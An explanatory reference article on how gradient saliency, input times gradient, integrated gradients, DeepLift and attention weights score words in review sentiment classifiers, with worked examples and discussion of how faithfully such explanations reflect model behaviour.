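# Gradient saliency and attention-based explanations for review classifiers: how they are computed and how faithful they are

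## Review classifiers, their data sets and what a faithful explanation is

A review classifier is a model that predicts the opinion expressed in a customer review, either as a star rating or simply as positive or negative. Reviews from Amazon, Yelp and the film site IMDB have long been used for training because their writers also give a rating. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was classified as positive. Explanation methods are meant to show why. A common kind scores each word by how much it supposedly mattered and displays the scores as a heat-map over the text. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, call such explanations local because they concern a single prediction, not the model's general behaviour.

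Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a sentiment model labels positive. Ranking the words by attention weights, which the network computes on its way to the answer, puts "gorgeous" and "seductive" at the top. Ranking them by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network, puts "a" and "movie" there. Almost any reader will prefer the adjectives because of what they know about English, but the question is what the model relied on, which may be something else.

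### From words to a label

Text enters a network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's vocabulary determines whether "seductive" stays whole or is split into two or three pieces, and if it is split, each piece gets its own score. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in the widely used model BERT-base. Later layers mix these vectors into contextualised representations, so the vector at the position of "movie" also holds information about "gorgeous". This mixing makes explanations much harder to interpret, because a high score at the position of "movie" may reflect the adjectives before it.

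At the end the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If the positive class has a logit of 1.27 and the negative class a logit of 0, the positive class gets a probability of 0.78. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

An attention layer sits somewhere between the embeddings and the logits. It gives each position i a weight α_i, never negative, with all the weights adding up to 1, and its output is the weighted sum of the representations h_i:

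v = Σ_i α_i h_i

Suppose the weights on the five words of the review are 0.05, 0.45, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05, so the position of "gorgeous" gets nearly half of the total weight. Each weight α_i sets only how much of h_i goes into the sum, so reading the weights as importance scores, as people do, can mislead. If the layers after the sum barely change their output in response to h_i's contribution, a weight of 0.45 has little effect on the label.

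### Small attention networks, BERT and language models

The 2019 debate over attention was based on fairly small networks. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained some networks with a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions, so any word can affect the representation at any position. Others had a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, or no encoder, so attention worked directly on the embeddings. In their "flat" networks, a single attention layer weighs all the words of the review. In their hierarchical networks, attention first combines words into sentences and then sentences into a review. They tested only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical networks the tested weights apply to sentences.

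BERT, which Google released in 2018, combines information across tokens almost entirely through attention. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and for every position, each head computes its own weights over all the positions. A token therefore has 144 attention weights for each position that attends to it, so getting one score per token requires selecting some of these weights or averaging them. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned a pretrained BERT-base, meaning that they trained it further on labelled reviews.

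Decoder language models, such as GPT and Llama, predict the next token of a text, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A prompt can turn such a model into a classifier. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) uses a prompt that contains an IMDB review and the instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative". The logit to explain then belongs to a word in the model's vocabulary, and the instruction tokens can also receive scores. Basu and Chakraborty ran seven decoder models with openly available weights, including GPT-2, the largest of the seven having 8 billion parameters. Gradient and attention scores both require access to the model's internals, which a chat window does not provide.

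### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, so an explanation can have either property without the other.

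Some IMDB reviewers include a score, such as 7/10, in their text. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a classifier based on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, to 95.9% accuracy on two-class IMDB, then searched for small edits that would reverse its predictions. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports their observation that changing the number in the text often flips the prediction. If a review ended "a warm, beautifully acted film, 8/10", an explanation might highlight "warm" and "beautifully", which would look plausible. But if the classifier in fact relied on the 8/10, the explanation would be unfaithful. It would also hide a defect that the developer would want to know about, because such a classifier may do worse on reviews without a number.

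The stakes with film reviews are low. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a higher-stakes case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

Asking people which explanation is better doesn't show which is more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would trust the predictions with better-looking heat-maps and so make better decisions, even though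 the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct labels from the test, because explanations should be just as faithful for wrong predictions as for right ones.

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the two properties are correlated. For three language models, they compared the explanations' results on a removal test with the overlap between the top-scored words and the words human annotators had marked. They found no correlation (|r| below 0.04), but with about 400 examples per model, they could easily have missed one weaker than 0.14. The texts were sentence pairs from a logical-inference task, so the question remains open for reviews.

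Faithfulness therefore has to be measured indirectly, most often by erasure, which means removing the words with the highest scores and checking how the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats the validation of such tests as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies for it can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, instead of classing it as faithful or unfaithful, because any heat-map simplifies the model and somebody will always find a counter-example. They suggest that a method might fail on question answering and still do well enough on movie review sentiment.

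### The data sets and their versions

This makes it important to know which task a result comes from, but the usual data set names don't reliably identify it. "IMDB" can mean a 2014 set by Diao and colleagues, with ratings from 1 to 10, or a 2011 set by Maas and colleagues, with two classes. The survey *Deep Learning-based Sentiment Classification* (2023) calls a ten-class version IMDb-F and a two-class version IMDb-P. Another survey, *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), uses plain "IMDB" for the two-class set.

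In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built five-star and two-class versions of Yelp and Amazon, each pair from the same raw reviews. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of their paper, reports that the raw Amazon reviews ran from 3 to 32,788 characters and that the team kept only those between 100 and 1,014, which partly explains why the Amazon texts are so short. For two-class Amazon, they counted 1 and 2 stars as negative and 4 and 5 as positive, and dropped the 3-star reviews because some were not clearly either. For two-class Yelp, they describe 3 and 4 stars as positive and do not mention 5. This may be a slip, but Chrysostomou and Aletras repeat the wording.

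Chrysostomou and Aletras also used a different Amazon task, in which they sorted reviews from three product categories into negative, neutral and positive. The reviews came from a collection that Ni and colleagues published in 2019.

In the table, the lengths in words are Serrano and Smith's counts. The others are the average sequence lengths that Chrysostomou and Aletras give for their test sets, so the two are only roughly comparable.

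| Data set | Classes | Training reviews | Test reviews | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ratings (Diao and colleagues) | 10 | 122,121, including development set | 13,548 | 395 words |
| IMDB, sentiment (Maas and colleagues) | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 247 |
| Yelp, stars | 5 | 650,000 | 50,000 | 125 words |
| Yelp, sentiment | 2 | 560,000 | 38,000 | 153 |
| Amazon, stars | 5 | 3,000,000 | 650,000 | 73 words |
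| Amazon, sentiment | 2 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | not known |
| Amazon Digital Music (Ni and colleagues) | 3 | 122,552 | 25,444 | 38 |
| Amazon Pantry (Ni and colleagues) | 3 | 99,423 | 20,642 | 24 |
| Amazon Musical Instruments (Ni and colleagues) | 3 | 167,145 | 34,702 | 65 |

For two-class IMDB, Chrysostomou and Aletras worked with a smaller split of 20,000 training, 2,500 development and 2,500 test reviews.

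The versions differ a lot in difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the lowest error rate was 4.36% on two-class Yelp reviews and 37.95% on five-star Yelp reviews. Serrano and Smith's recurrent hierarchical network classified only 50.3% of ten-class IMDB reviews correctly. A model that gives 7 and 8 out of 10 similar probabilities can change its prediction after losing very little text, while a model that gives "positive" a high probability may need to lose a great deal. The three-class Amazon sets are also badly unbalanced. In Digital Music, about 94% of the test reviews fall in one class. A classifier with little text left may default to the most common class, and if it had already predicted that class, removing words appears to have no effect.

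A heat-map marks some parts of a text as more important than others, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumes the parts contribute independently. Long reviews, however, often repeat the same opinion. If a film review calls the acting superb, praises the script and ends by recommending the film, removing "superb" will probably leave the label positive, even if the model used the word. Similarly, Serrano and Smith found that removing the single item with the highest attention weight left the prediction unchanged in the vast majority of cases, which they attributed partly to evidence being spread across the document.

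A few words can be enough to predict a review's label. Chrysostomou and Aletras retrained BERT on just 2% of the tokens of each two-class IMDB review, about five tokens on average, selected by attention times gradient. The classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes) of 87.9, against 91.1 with the full text. A model with access to the whole review selected those tokens, so the result doesn't show that any five would be enough. Still, a long review may well contain several sets of tokens that are each enough to predict the label, and removing one set leaves the others in place.

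The number of words removed also grows with the length of the text. Removing the top fifth of the words takes one word from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", about 15 from an average five-star Amazon review and 79 from an average ten-class IMDB review. A review missing 79 words may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the prediction can change for that reason alone.

### Three meanings of "gradient"

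A gradient gives, for each of a set of numbers inside the network, the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. Papers on review classifiers differ in which numbers they choose and how they use the result, and findings for one version do not carry over to another. Plain gradient saliency takes the gradient with respect to a token's embedding and usually scores the token by the gradient's length, which Ross and colleagues compute by adding up absolute values. Input times gradient (x∇x), one of the methods that Chrysostomou and Aletras compare, is the dot product of that gradient with the embedding, so a score can be negative. Serrano and Smith use "gradient" to mean the attention gradient (∇α), which is taken with respect to an attention weight. It therefore scores whatever the attention layer combines, which may be embeddings, contextualised representations or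 whole sentences.

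## How gradient saliency scores a token

Plain gradient saliency and input times gradient differ only in their final step. In both methods, the network classifies the review, then a backward pass computes how sensitive the result is to each number in each token's embedding. The final step turns those sensitivities into one score per token, and the difference in this step can reverse the ranking of the tokens.

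The idea comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, which computes the score of a class c as a weighted sum of the pixel values I:

S_c(I) = w·I + b

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" starts with a linear image classifier and takes the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for small changes to a particular image it behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the derivatives of S_c, the score for class c, with respect to the pixels. The paper credits Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010.

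Even in a linear model, a pixel with the value 0 adds nothing to the sum, however large its weight. Plain gradient saliency scores a pixel in such a model by its weight alone, while input times gradient multiplies the weight by the pixel's value.

### One gradient vector per token

In a review classifier, embeddings take the place of pixels. The forward pass turns the embeddings x_i into logits. The user then picks one output f to explain, such as the logit of the positive class. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation starts from f and goes back through the network layer by layer, multiplying derivatives according to the chain rule, until it reaches the embeddings. This gives one gradient vector per token:

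g_i = ∂f/∂x_i

Training uses the same algorithm but then adjusts the network's weights, which stay fixed here. In BERT-base each g_i has 768 numbers, so a review of 247 tokens, the average for two-class IMDB, yields 189,696 numbers.

A token's gradient depends on the rest of the review, because the backward pass goes through all the layers that combine information across tokens. "Good" can have very different gradients in "a good film" and "not a good film". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) counts this as an advantage over attention weights, which reflect only one point on the path from the embeddings to the output.

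### Logit, probability or loss

Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. They argued that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They made this argument about a different procedure, which generates an image that maximises a class, and it is less convincing for a review's label, which depends on how the classes compare. With two classes, the gradient of the positive probability is

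∇p_pos = p_pos (1 − p_pos) (∇z_pos − ∇z_neg)

The gradient of the positive logit alone may give a high score to a token that raises both logits equally and so has no effect on the label.

The factor in front of the last bracket is the same for every token in a review, so it affects comparisons between reviews but not the ranking of tokens within one. The factor is 0.17 at a probability of 0.78 and 0.001 at 0.999, so a very confident prediction gives every token a tiny score.

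The loss, which training minimises, is usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For a review labelled positive, the gradient of the loss is the same bracket, (∇z_pos − ∇z_neg), multiplied by −(1 − p_pos). Gradient lengths therefore rank the tokens in the same order as they do for the probability, while dot products change sign. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, computed the loss as if the opposite of the predicted label were correct, to make the loss as large as possible. For a review that the model classifies as positive, this changes the factor to p_pos, so the scores stay large when the model is confident, but the ranking by length is still the same.

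For two-class reviews, the choice that can change the token ranking is whether to explain a single logit or a quantity that compares the two logits. With five star ratings, the gradient of one rating's probability compares that rating's logit with the probability-weighted average of all five. If the model predicts 4 stars and gives nearly all the remaining probability to 5, the scores mostly measure how sensitive the choice between 4 and 5 is to each token.

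Papers differ on whether they take the gradient of the class score or of the loss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, give a formula with the class score but describe their plots as derivatives of the loss. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018), which shows saliency maps of two IMDB reviews, explicitly starts the backward pass from the prediction rather than the loss. Li and colleagues' formula also takes c to be the correct class. If the classifier gets a review wrong, the formula then explains a class that the classifier did not predict, so an explanation of the model's behaviour should use the predicted class.

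A language model produces thousands of logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, so we have to choose which output to explain. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) explains the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a dispreferred one. It uses this output to find tokens that push a model towards toxic or untruthful answers, but the same output suits a model that has to answer "positive" or "negative". If each answer is a single token, this equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels.

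### From a vector to a single number

A grey image has one derivative per pixel, which can be plotted directly as a heat-map. A colour image has three, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. Reducing several derivatives to one score matters much more for text, because the network represents each word by a whole vector, and a reader can't interpret one embedding dimension out of 768. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) calls the rule for combining the dimensions a "composition scheme".

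Words also differ from pixels in how they can change. Making a pixel slightly brighter still gives an image, but the vocabulary is a finite list of vectors, so a small change to the embedding of "witty" gives a vector that belongs to no word. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot. Denil and colleagues applied this interpretation to words, although nobody can edit a review by changing a word very little. The gradient accurately describes how the network responds to tiny changes in an embedding, but using it to predict the effect of a real edit means extrapolating. For instance, replacing a token's embedding x with another word's embedding x′ changes f by roughly g·(x′ − x), and this estimate may be poor because x′ can be far from x.

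The table lists the common reductions and applies them to two invented tokens. Token A has gradient (0.6, −0.8) and embedding (0.4, 0.3). Token B has gradient (0.3, 0.4) and embedding (1, 1).

| Reduction | Formula | Keeps a sign? | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length | √(Σ_j g_j²) | no | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| L1 length | Σ_j abs(g_j) | no | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Largest component | max_j abs(g_j) | no | 0.8 | 0.4 |
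| Mean | (1/d) Σ_j g_j | yes | −0.1 | 0.35 |
| Dot product with the embedding | Σ_j x_j g_j | yes | 0 | 0.7 |
| Absolute dot product | abs(Σ_j x_j g_j) | no | 0 | 0.7 |
| Length of the products | √(Σ_j (x_j g_j)²) | no | 0.34 | 0.5 |

Both lengths and the largest component rank A first, and every other reduction ranks B first. The gradients are the same throughout, so the disagreement comes entirely from the reduction. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) offers the L2 length and the absolute dot product as two ways to score a word, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

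The L1 and L2 lengths can rank tokens differently. A gradient of (1, 0) has a slightly greater L2 length than one of (0.7, 0.7) (1.0 against 0.99), but a much smaller L1 length (1.0 against 1.4). The mean is harder to justify than either length. It measures how the classifier's score changes when every number in the embedding rises by the same small amount, and there is no reason for that direction to be meaningful. Positive and negative components also cancel out, so a token with a large gradient can have a mean of zero. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the cancellation and ranks tokens exactly as the L1 length does.

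"Input times gradient" is also ambiguous. In this reference it means the dot product, as in Bastings and Filippova's work. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use it for the length of the vector of elementwise products, which gives token A a score of 0.34 instead of 0. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a 2021 evaluation of such methods on text classifiers, concludes that the choice of how to reduce a gradient vector to a single number can matter a lot.

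### What the length and the dot product measure

Both quantities follow from the same approximation. If the embedding of token i changes by a small vector δ while everything else stays fixed, then

f(x_i + δ) ≈ f(x_i) + g_i·δ

The L2 length of the gradient g measures how much f could change if δ pointed in the worst possible direction. Liu and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which g·δ is never greater than the length of g times the length of δ. The two are equal when δ points the same way as g, so among all changes of length at most ε, the largest first-order effect is ε times the L2 length of g. Moving token A's embedding by 0.1 in this direction, from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.46, 0.22), raises f by about 0.1. Moving token B's embedding the same distance along its own gradient raises f by only 0.05. If each component of the embedding can instead change by up to ε separately,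 the largest first-order effect is ε times the L1 length.

The dot product concerns one particular change, which is setting the embedding to zero. Substituting δ = −x_i gives

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ x_i·g_i

Bastings and Filippova list occlusion as a separate method. It computes the exact change in the network's output when a token's embedding is zeroed, which requires running the network again. Input times gradient estimates this change without the extra run. Suppose the output f is the difference between the positive and negative logits and equals 1.27, which gives a positive probability of 0.78. Zeroing token B should lower f by about 0.7, to 0.57, and the probability to 0.64. Zeroing token A should change nothing, even though the network is very sensitive to A's embedding, because the gradient is at a right angle to the direction in which zeroing moves the embedding.

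The dot product also equals the length of the gradient times the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. Token B's embedding is almost three times as long as A's and nearly parallel to B's gradient, and both properties increase B's score.

Bastings and Filippova, following Ancona and colleagues, call the gradient's length "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for the dot product, on the grounds that a word's importance depends on the actual input vector. Their distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle which score is more faithful. The dot product estimates what a word contributed, which is usually what people want to know, but it extrapolates over the whole length of the embedding. The gradient's length is more reliable because it requires only a tiny step, but it measures sensitivity to small changes in the embedding, which few readers of a heat-map are looking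 for.

Setting a word's embedding to zero keeps its position in the input but fills it with a vector that normally stands for no token, so the effect can differ from deleting the word. If an erasure test replaces words with a mask token whose embedding is m, the matching estimate is g·(x − m), which can rank tokens differently from g·x. BERT adds a position vector to each token's own vector before the first layer, so x can be either the token's vector or the sum. This choice changes the dot product, even though the gradient is the same for both.

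The sign of the dot product shows whether a token supports or opposes the explained class. In a positive review that ends "but far too long", the word "long" might score −0.3, so zeroing its embedding should raise the positive logit. The gradient's length would show only that the model is sensitive to the word, and could colour "long" and "gorgeous" alike. Taking the absolute value of the dot product also discards the sign.

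In a linear model, the dot products of all the tokens add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the review and for all-zero embeddings. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that this depends on linearity, so in a real network the scores are not shares of a fixed total. Integrated gradients is a method that averages gradients along the way from a baseline to the input, and they describe input times gradient as the version with a zero baseline and one step.

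### From images to film reviews

In June 2014, Denil and colleagues applied the gradient saliency technique for images to IMDB reviews, six months after the technique appeared. Their convolutional network combined word embeddings into a vector for each sentence, then combined the sentence vectors into a vector for the review. They scored each sentence by the dot product of its vector with the gradient, and used the highest-scoring sentences as a summary.

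That December, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, worked out the same calculation for words. They wanted a derivative with respect to the word itself, not its embedding. They therefore represented each word as a list with one entry for each of the 29,493 words in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding table by this list picks out the word's embedding x_i, so the derivative with respect to the 1 is

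Σ_j g_ij x_ij = g_i·x_i

Changing the 1 to 0 would leave a zero embedding, so this derivation and the zeroing estimate give the same formula. They then used the absolute value as the word's score.

A Naïve Bayes classifier trained on full reviews provided a separate test of the extracted sentences. It classified 83.04% of the test reviews correctly when given the full text, 82.84% when given only the top fifth of the sentences, and 73.20% when given a random fifth. The method evidently found sentences that express the reviewer's opinion. But because a different model did the classifying, the result is only weak evidence of whether the convolutional network had relied on those sentences.

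Li and colleagues applied the plain gradient to sentiment analysis the following year. They trained three recurrent networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, and plotted the absolute value of the derivative for each of the 60 embedding dimensions, with one row per word. Readers had to judge each word's overall saliency by looking at its row. In "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in all three networks, most clearly in the bidirectional one. They chose such sentences because "hate" is an obvious sign of sentiment, so the heat-maps were plausible, but they did not test faithfulness by removing the word. They averaged over the dimensions to get one value per word only in a second experiment, on networks that reproduce their input sentence.

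### Merging word pieces

When the vocabulary splits a word into pieces, each piece has its own score, and a heat-map of words then needs those scores combined into one. Suppose "seductive" consists of three pieces with dot products of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, and "witty" is a single token with 0.25. Adding the piece scores gives "seductive" 0.4 and ranks it above "witty", while averaging them gives it 0.13 and ranks it below.

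Adding is the natural way to merge the dot products of a word's pieces, because the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing all the pieces at once is the sum of their separate estimates. Adding gradient lengths corresponds to letting each piece move by up to ε. But lengths are never negative, so each extra piece can only raise the sum, and a word may rank highly just because the vocabulary splits it. Averaging removes this advantage but penalises a word in which only one piece matters, and taking the maximum ignores all but the highest-scoring piece. The results of an erasure test that removes whole words therefore depend on the merging rule as well as the gradient method, and a fair comparison needs the same rule for each method or a reason for using different ones.

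### The cost of a backward pass

Gradient saliency scores every token in a review with one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the review's length. Occlusion needs n + 1 forward passes for n tokens, as Bastings and Filippova note, which means 248 for an average two-class IMDB review. Attention weights take slightly less compute than gradient saliency because the forward pass already produces them.

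Liu and colleagues timed a translation prompt on a single graphics card, using a Llama 3.2 model, and measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass. The backward pass was fast partly because they switched off the gradients for the model's weights, which only training needs. If a 247-token review took as long as their prompt, computing the gradient scores would take about a tenth of a second, while running the occlusions one after another would take 17 seconds. Each explained output needs its own backward pass, so explaining all five star ratings of a Yelp review takes five backward passes, though they can share one forward pass.

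## Where gradient saliency goes wrong on text

A backward pass takes little compute because it measures every slope at a single point, the review as written. The slopes at that point can be near zero even if the words contributed a great deal to the output.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input:

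f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output f(x) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so plain gradient saliency gives x a score of 0. Input times gradient also gives 0, because 2 × 0 = 0.

A review classifier can contain many units that level off like this. Suppose one of them responds to praise, and the score for the positive class is

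f = 3 · min(1, g + w) + 0.1 · m

where g, w and m are 1 if the review contains "gorgeous", "witty" and "movie", and 0 otherwise. If all three words are present, g + w is 2 and the praise unit is well past the point where it levels off. The gradients are then 0 for "gorgeous", 0 for "witty" and 0.1 for "movie", so "movie" ranks first although it supplies only 0.1 of a total of 3.1. Removing one word at a time gives the same misleading ranking, because either adjective alone keeps the unit at its maximum. Removing both lowers f by 3.

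The softmax at the end of the network also saturates when the model is confident, but this does less harm. In a two-class model, it shrinks every token's score by the same factor, p_pos(1 − p_pos), and leaves the ranking intact. A saturated unit inside the network shrinks only the gradients that pass through it, which lowers the scores of some tokens and not others.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid plain gradients partly because gradients can shrink when a model is confident. But for single-token answers, the softmax cancels out of the output they explain, so only saturation inside the network can distort their scores.

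### Integrated gradients and DeepLift

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of the input number x_j is

(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

and a token's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in f. In general the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). For the three words above, with a baseline in which all of them are absent, the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.1.

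In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points, each needing a forward and backward pass. With five steps, the one-input example uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them, which gives a score of 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. Nguyen and colleagues used five steps on language models, but they only needed to identify the three most influential tokens on each side, which requires less precision than an exact total.

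Based on Liu and colleagues' timings, integrated gradients would take about 2 seconds with 20 steps run one after another and about 29 seconds with 300, compared with 17 seconds for occlusion. Integrated gradients can therefore be slower than the exact method that gradients were supposed to approximate quickly.

The baseline also affects the result. If it is 1 instead of 0 in the one-input example, the score falls from 1 to 0, because f doesn't change between 1 and 2. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. For text they use all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that no real text has these embeddings, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents the limiting case of an unimportant word.

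A sentiment classifier may make a strong prediction for an all-zero baseline. If its positive probability is 0.9 for that baseline and 0.78 for the review, the scores for "positive" must add up to −0.12, even though the model classified the review as positive. The baseline can instead be the embedding of a mask token. Sarpong and Commey also list baselines sampled from the training data, whose results can be averaged.

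Integrated gradients can also rank tokens differently depending on whether it is applied to the probability or the logit difference. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p_pos(1 − p_pos). This factor varies along the line from the baseline to the input and gives the most weight to the parts where the model is least certain.

DeepLift, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016, also compares the input with a reference but doesn't use points in between. Where backpropagation uses a unit's slope, DeepLift divides the change in the unit's output from the reference by the change in its input. In the one-input network, moving x from 0 to 2 changes 1 − x from 1 to −1 and max(0, 1 − x) from 1 to 0. The ratio for the max unit is therefore 0.5, while its slope at x = 2 is 0. The network's two minus signs cancel, so multiplying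 0.5 by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios do not obey the chain rule in general. As a result, two networks that give the same output for every input can get different DeepLift scores if their internal computations differ. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLift converges to integrated gradients as the steps between reference and input become small.

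### Support or opposition?

The length of a gradient does not show its direction. In a two-class model, p_neg = 1 − p_pos, so the gradients of the two probabilities are opposites. If a token's gradient is (0.3, 0.4) for the positive class, it is (−0.3, −0.4) for the negative class, and both have length 0.5. A heat-map of gradient lengths is therefore identical for both classes and cannot show which words made the model choose one over the other.

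Ranking tokens by unsigned scores can mix those that raise a prediction with those that lower it, and the effects of removing them could cancel out. If an erasure test removes both "gorgeous" and "far too long" from a film review, the prediction may hardly change, although the model used both. Nguyen and colleagues removed tokens according to their signed scores instead, using integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially increased the models' preference for the preferred answer, while removing those with the most positive scores reduced it.

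The usual fix is to use input times gradient or integrated gradients and keep the sign. But the sign of input times gradient is only as reliable as the linear estimate it comes from, and that estimate has further problems in transformers (attention-based networks such as BERT, GPT and Llama).

### Why the scores don't add up in transformers

In networks where doubling the input doubles the output, the input-times-gradient scores add up exactly to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that layer normalisation and attention both break this property.

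Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a group of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation, which keeps activations on a similar scale. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and it also turns (6, 2) into (1, −1). Since doubling the input changes nothing, the scores before the normalisation add up to almost zero, whatever they add up to afterwards. Ali and colleagues derive the exact relation:

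sum before = ε / (ε + variance) × sum after

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one hundred-thousandth of the total is left.

BERT normalises the sum of each token's input vectors before the first attention layer, so scaling that sum has practically no effect on the rest of the network. If x is the sum before normalisation, x∇x is practically zero for every token. The score can still be non-zero if x is the token's own vector or the vector after normalisation, so the choice of x can determine whether the method produces a usable ranking.

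Attention causes a different error, because the representations determine both the values the layer sums and the weights it gives them. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 1 and −1, and the layer computes its weights by multiplying each number by a query of 1 and applying the softmax. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76. Input times gradient gives the two positions scores of 1.09 and 0.09, and gives the query 0.42. These scores add up to 1.60, more than twice the output. The excess is twice the covariance between the values and the numbers that enter the softmax, which matches Ali and colleagues' general formula.

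The errors can change the ranking as well as the total, because they don't scale every score by the same factor. Each position in each layer has its own normalisation, and the attention error varies between heads, so the explanation overcounts some heads and undercounts others.

Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. This leaves the forward pass and the prediction unchanged. In the attention example, the two positions then get scores of 0.88 and −0.12, which add up to the output of 0.76. The second score had the opposite sign before the fix. The fix also simplifies the gradient calculation, which reduced the average time per sentence from 0.017 to 0.012 seconds on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

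They tested the repair in two ways. The restoring test starts with a text containing only placeholders, puts the real tokens back from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the probability of the correct class along the way. The pruning test replaces tokens with placeholders, starting with those whose scores are closest to zero, and measures the squared change in the logits. Better scores produce a higher average probability in the restoring test and a smaller change in the pruning test.

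| Method | IMDB, restoring | SST-2, restoring | IMDB, pruning | SST-2, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Input times gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Constant normalisation divisor | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

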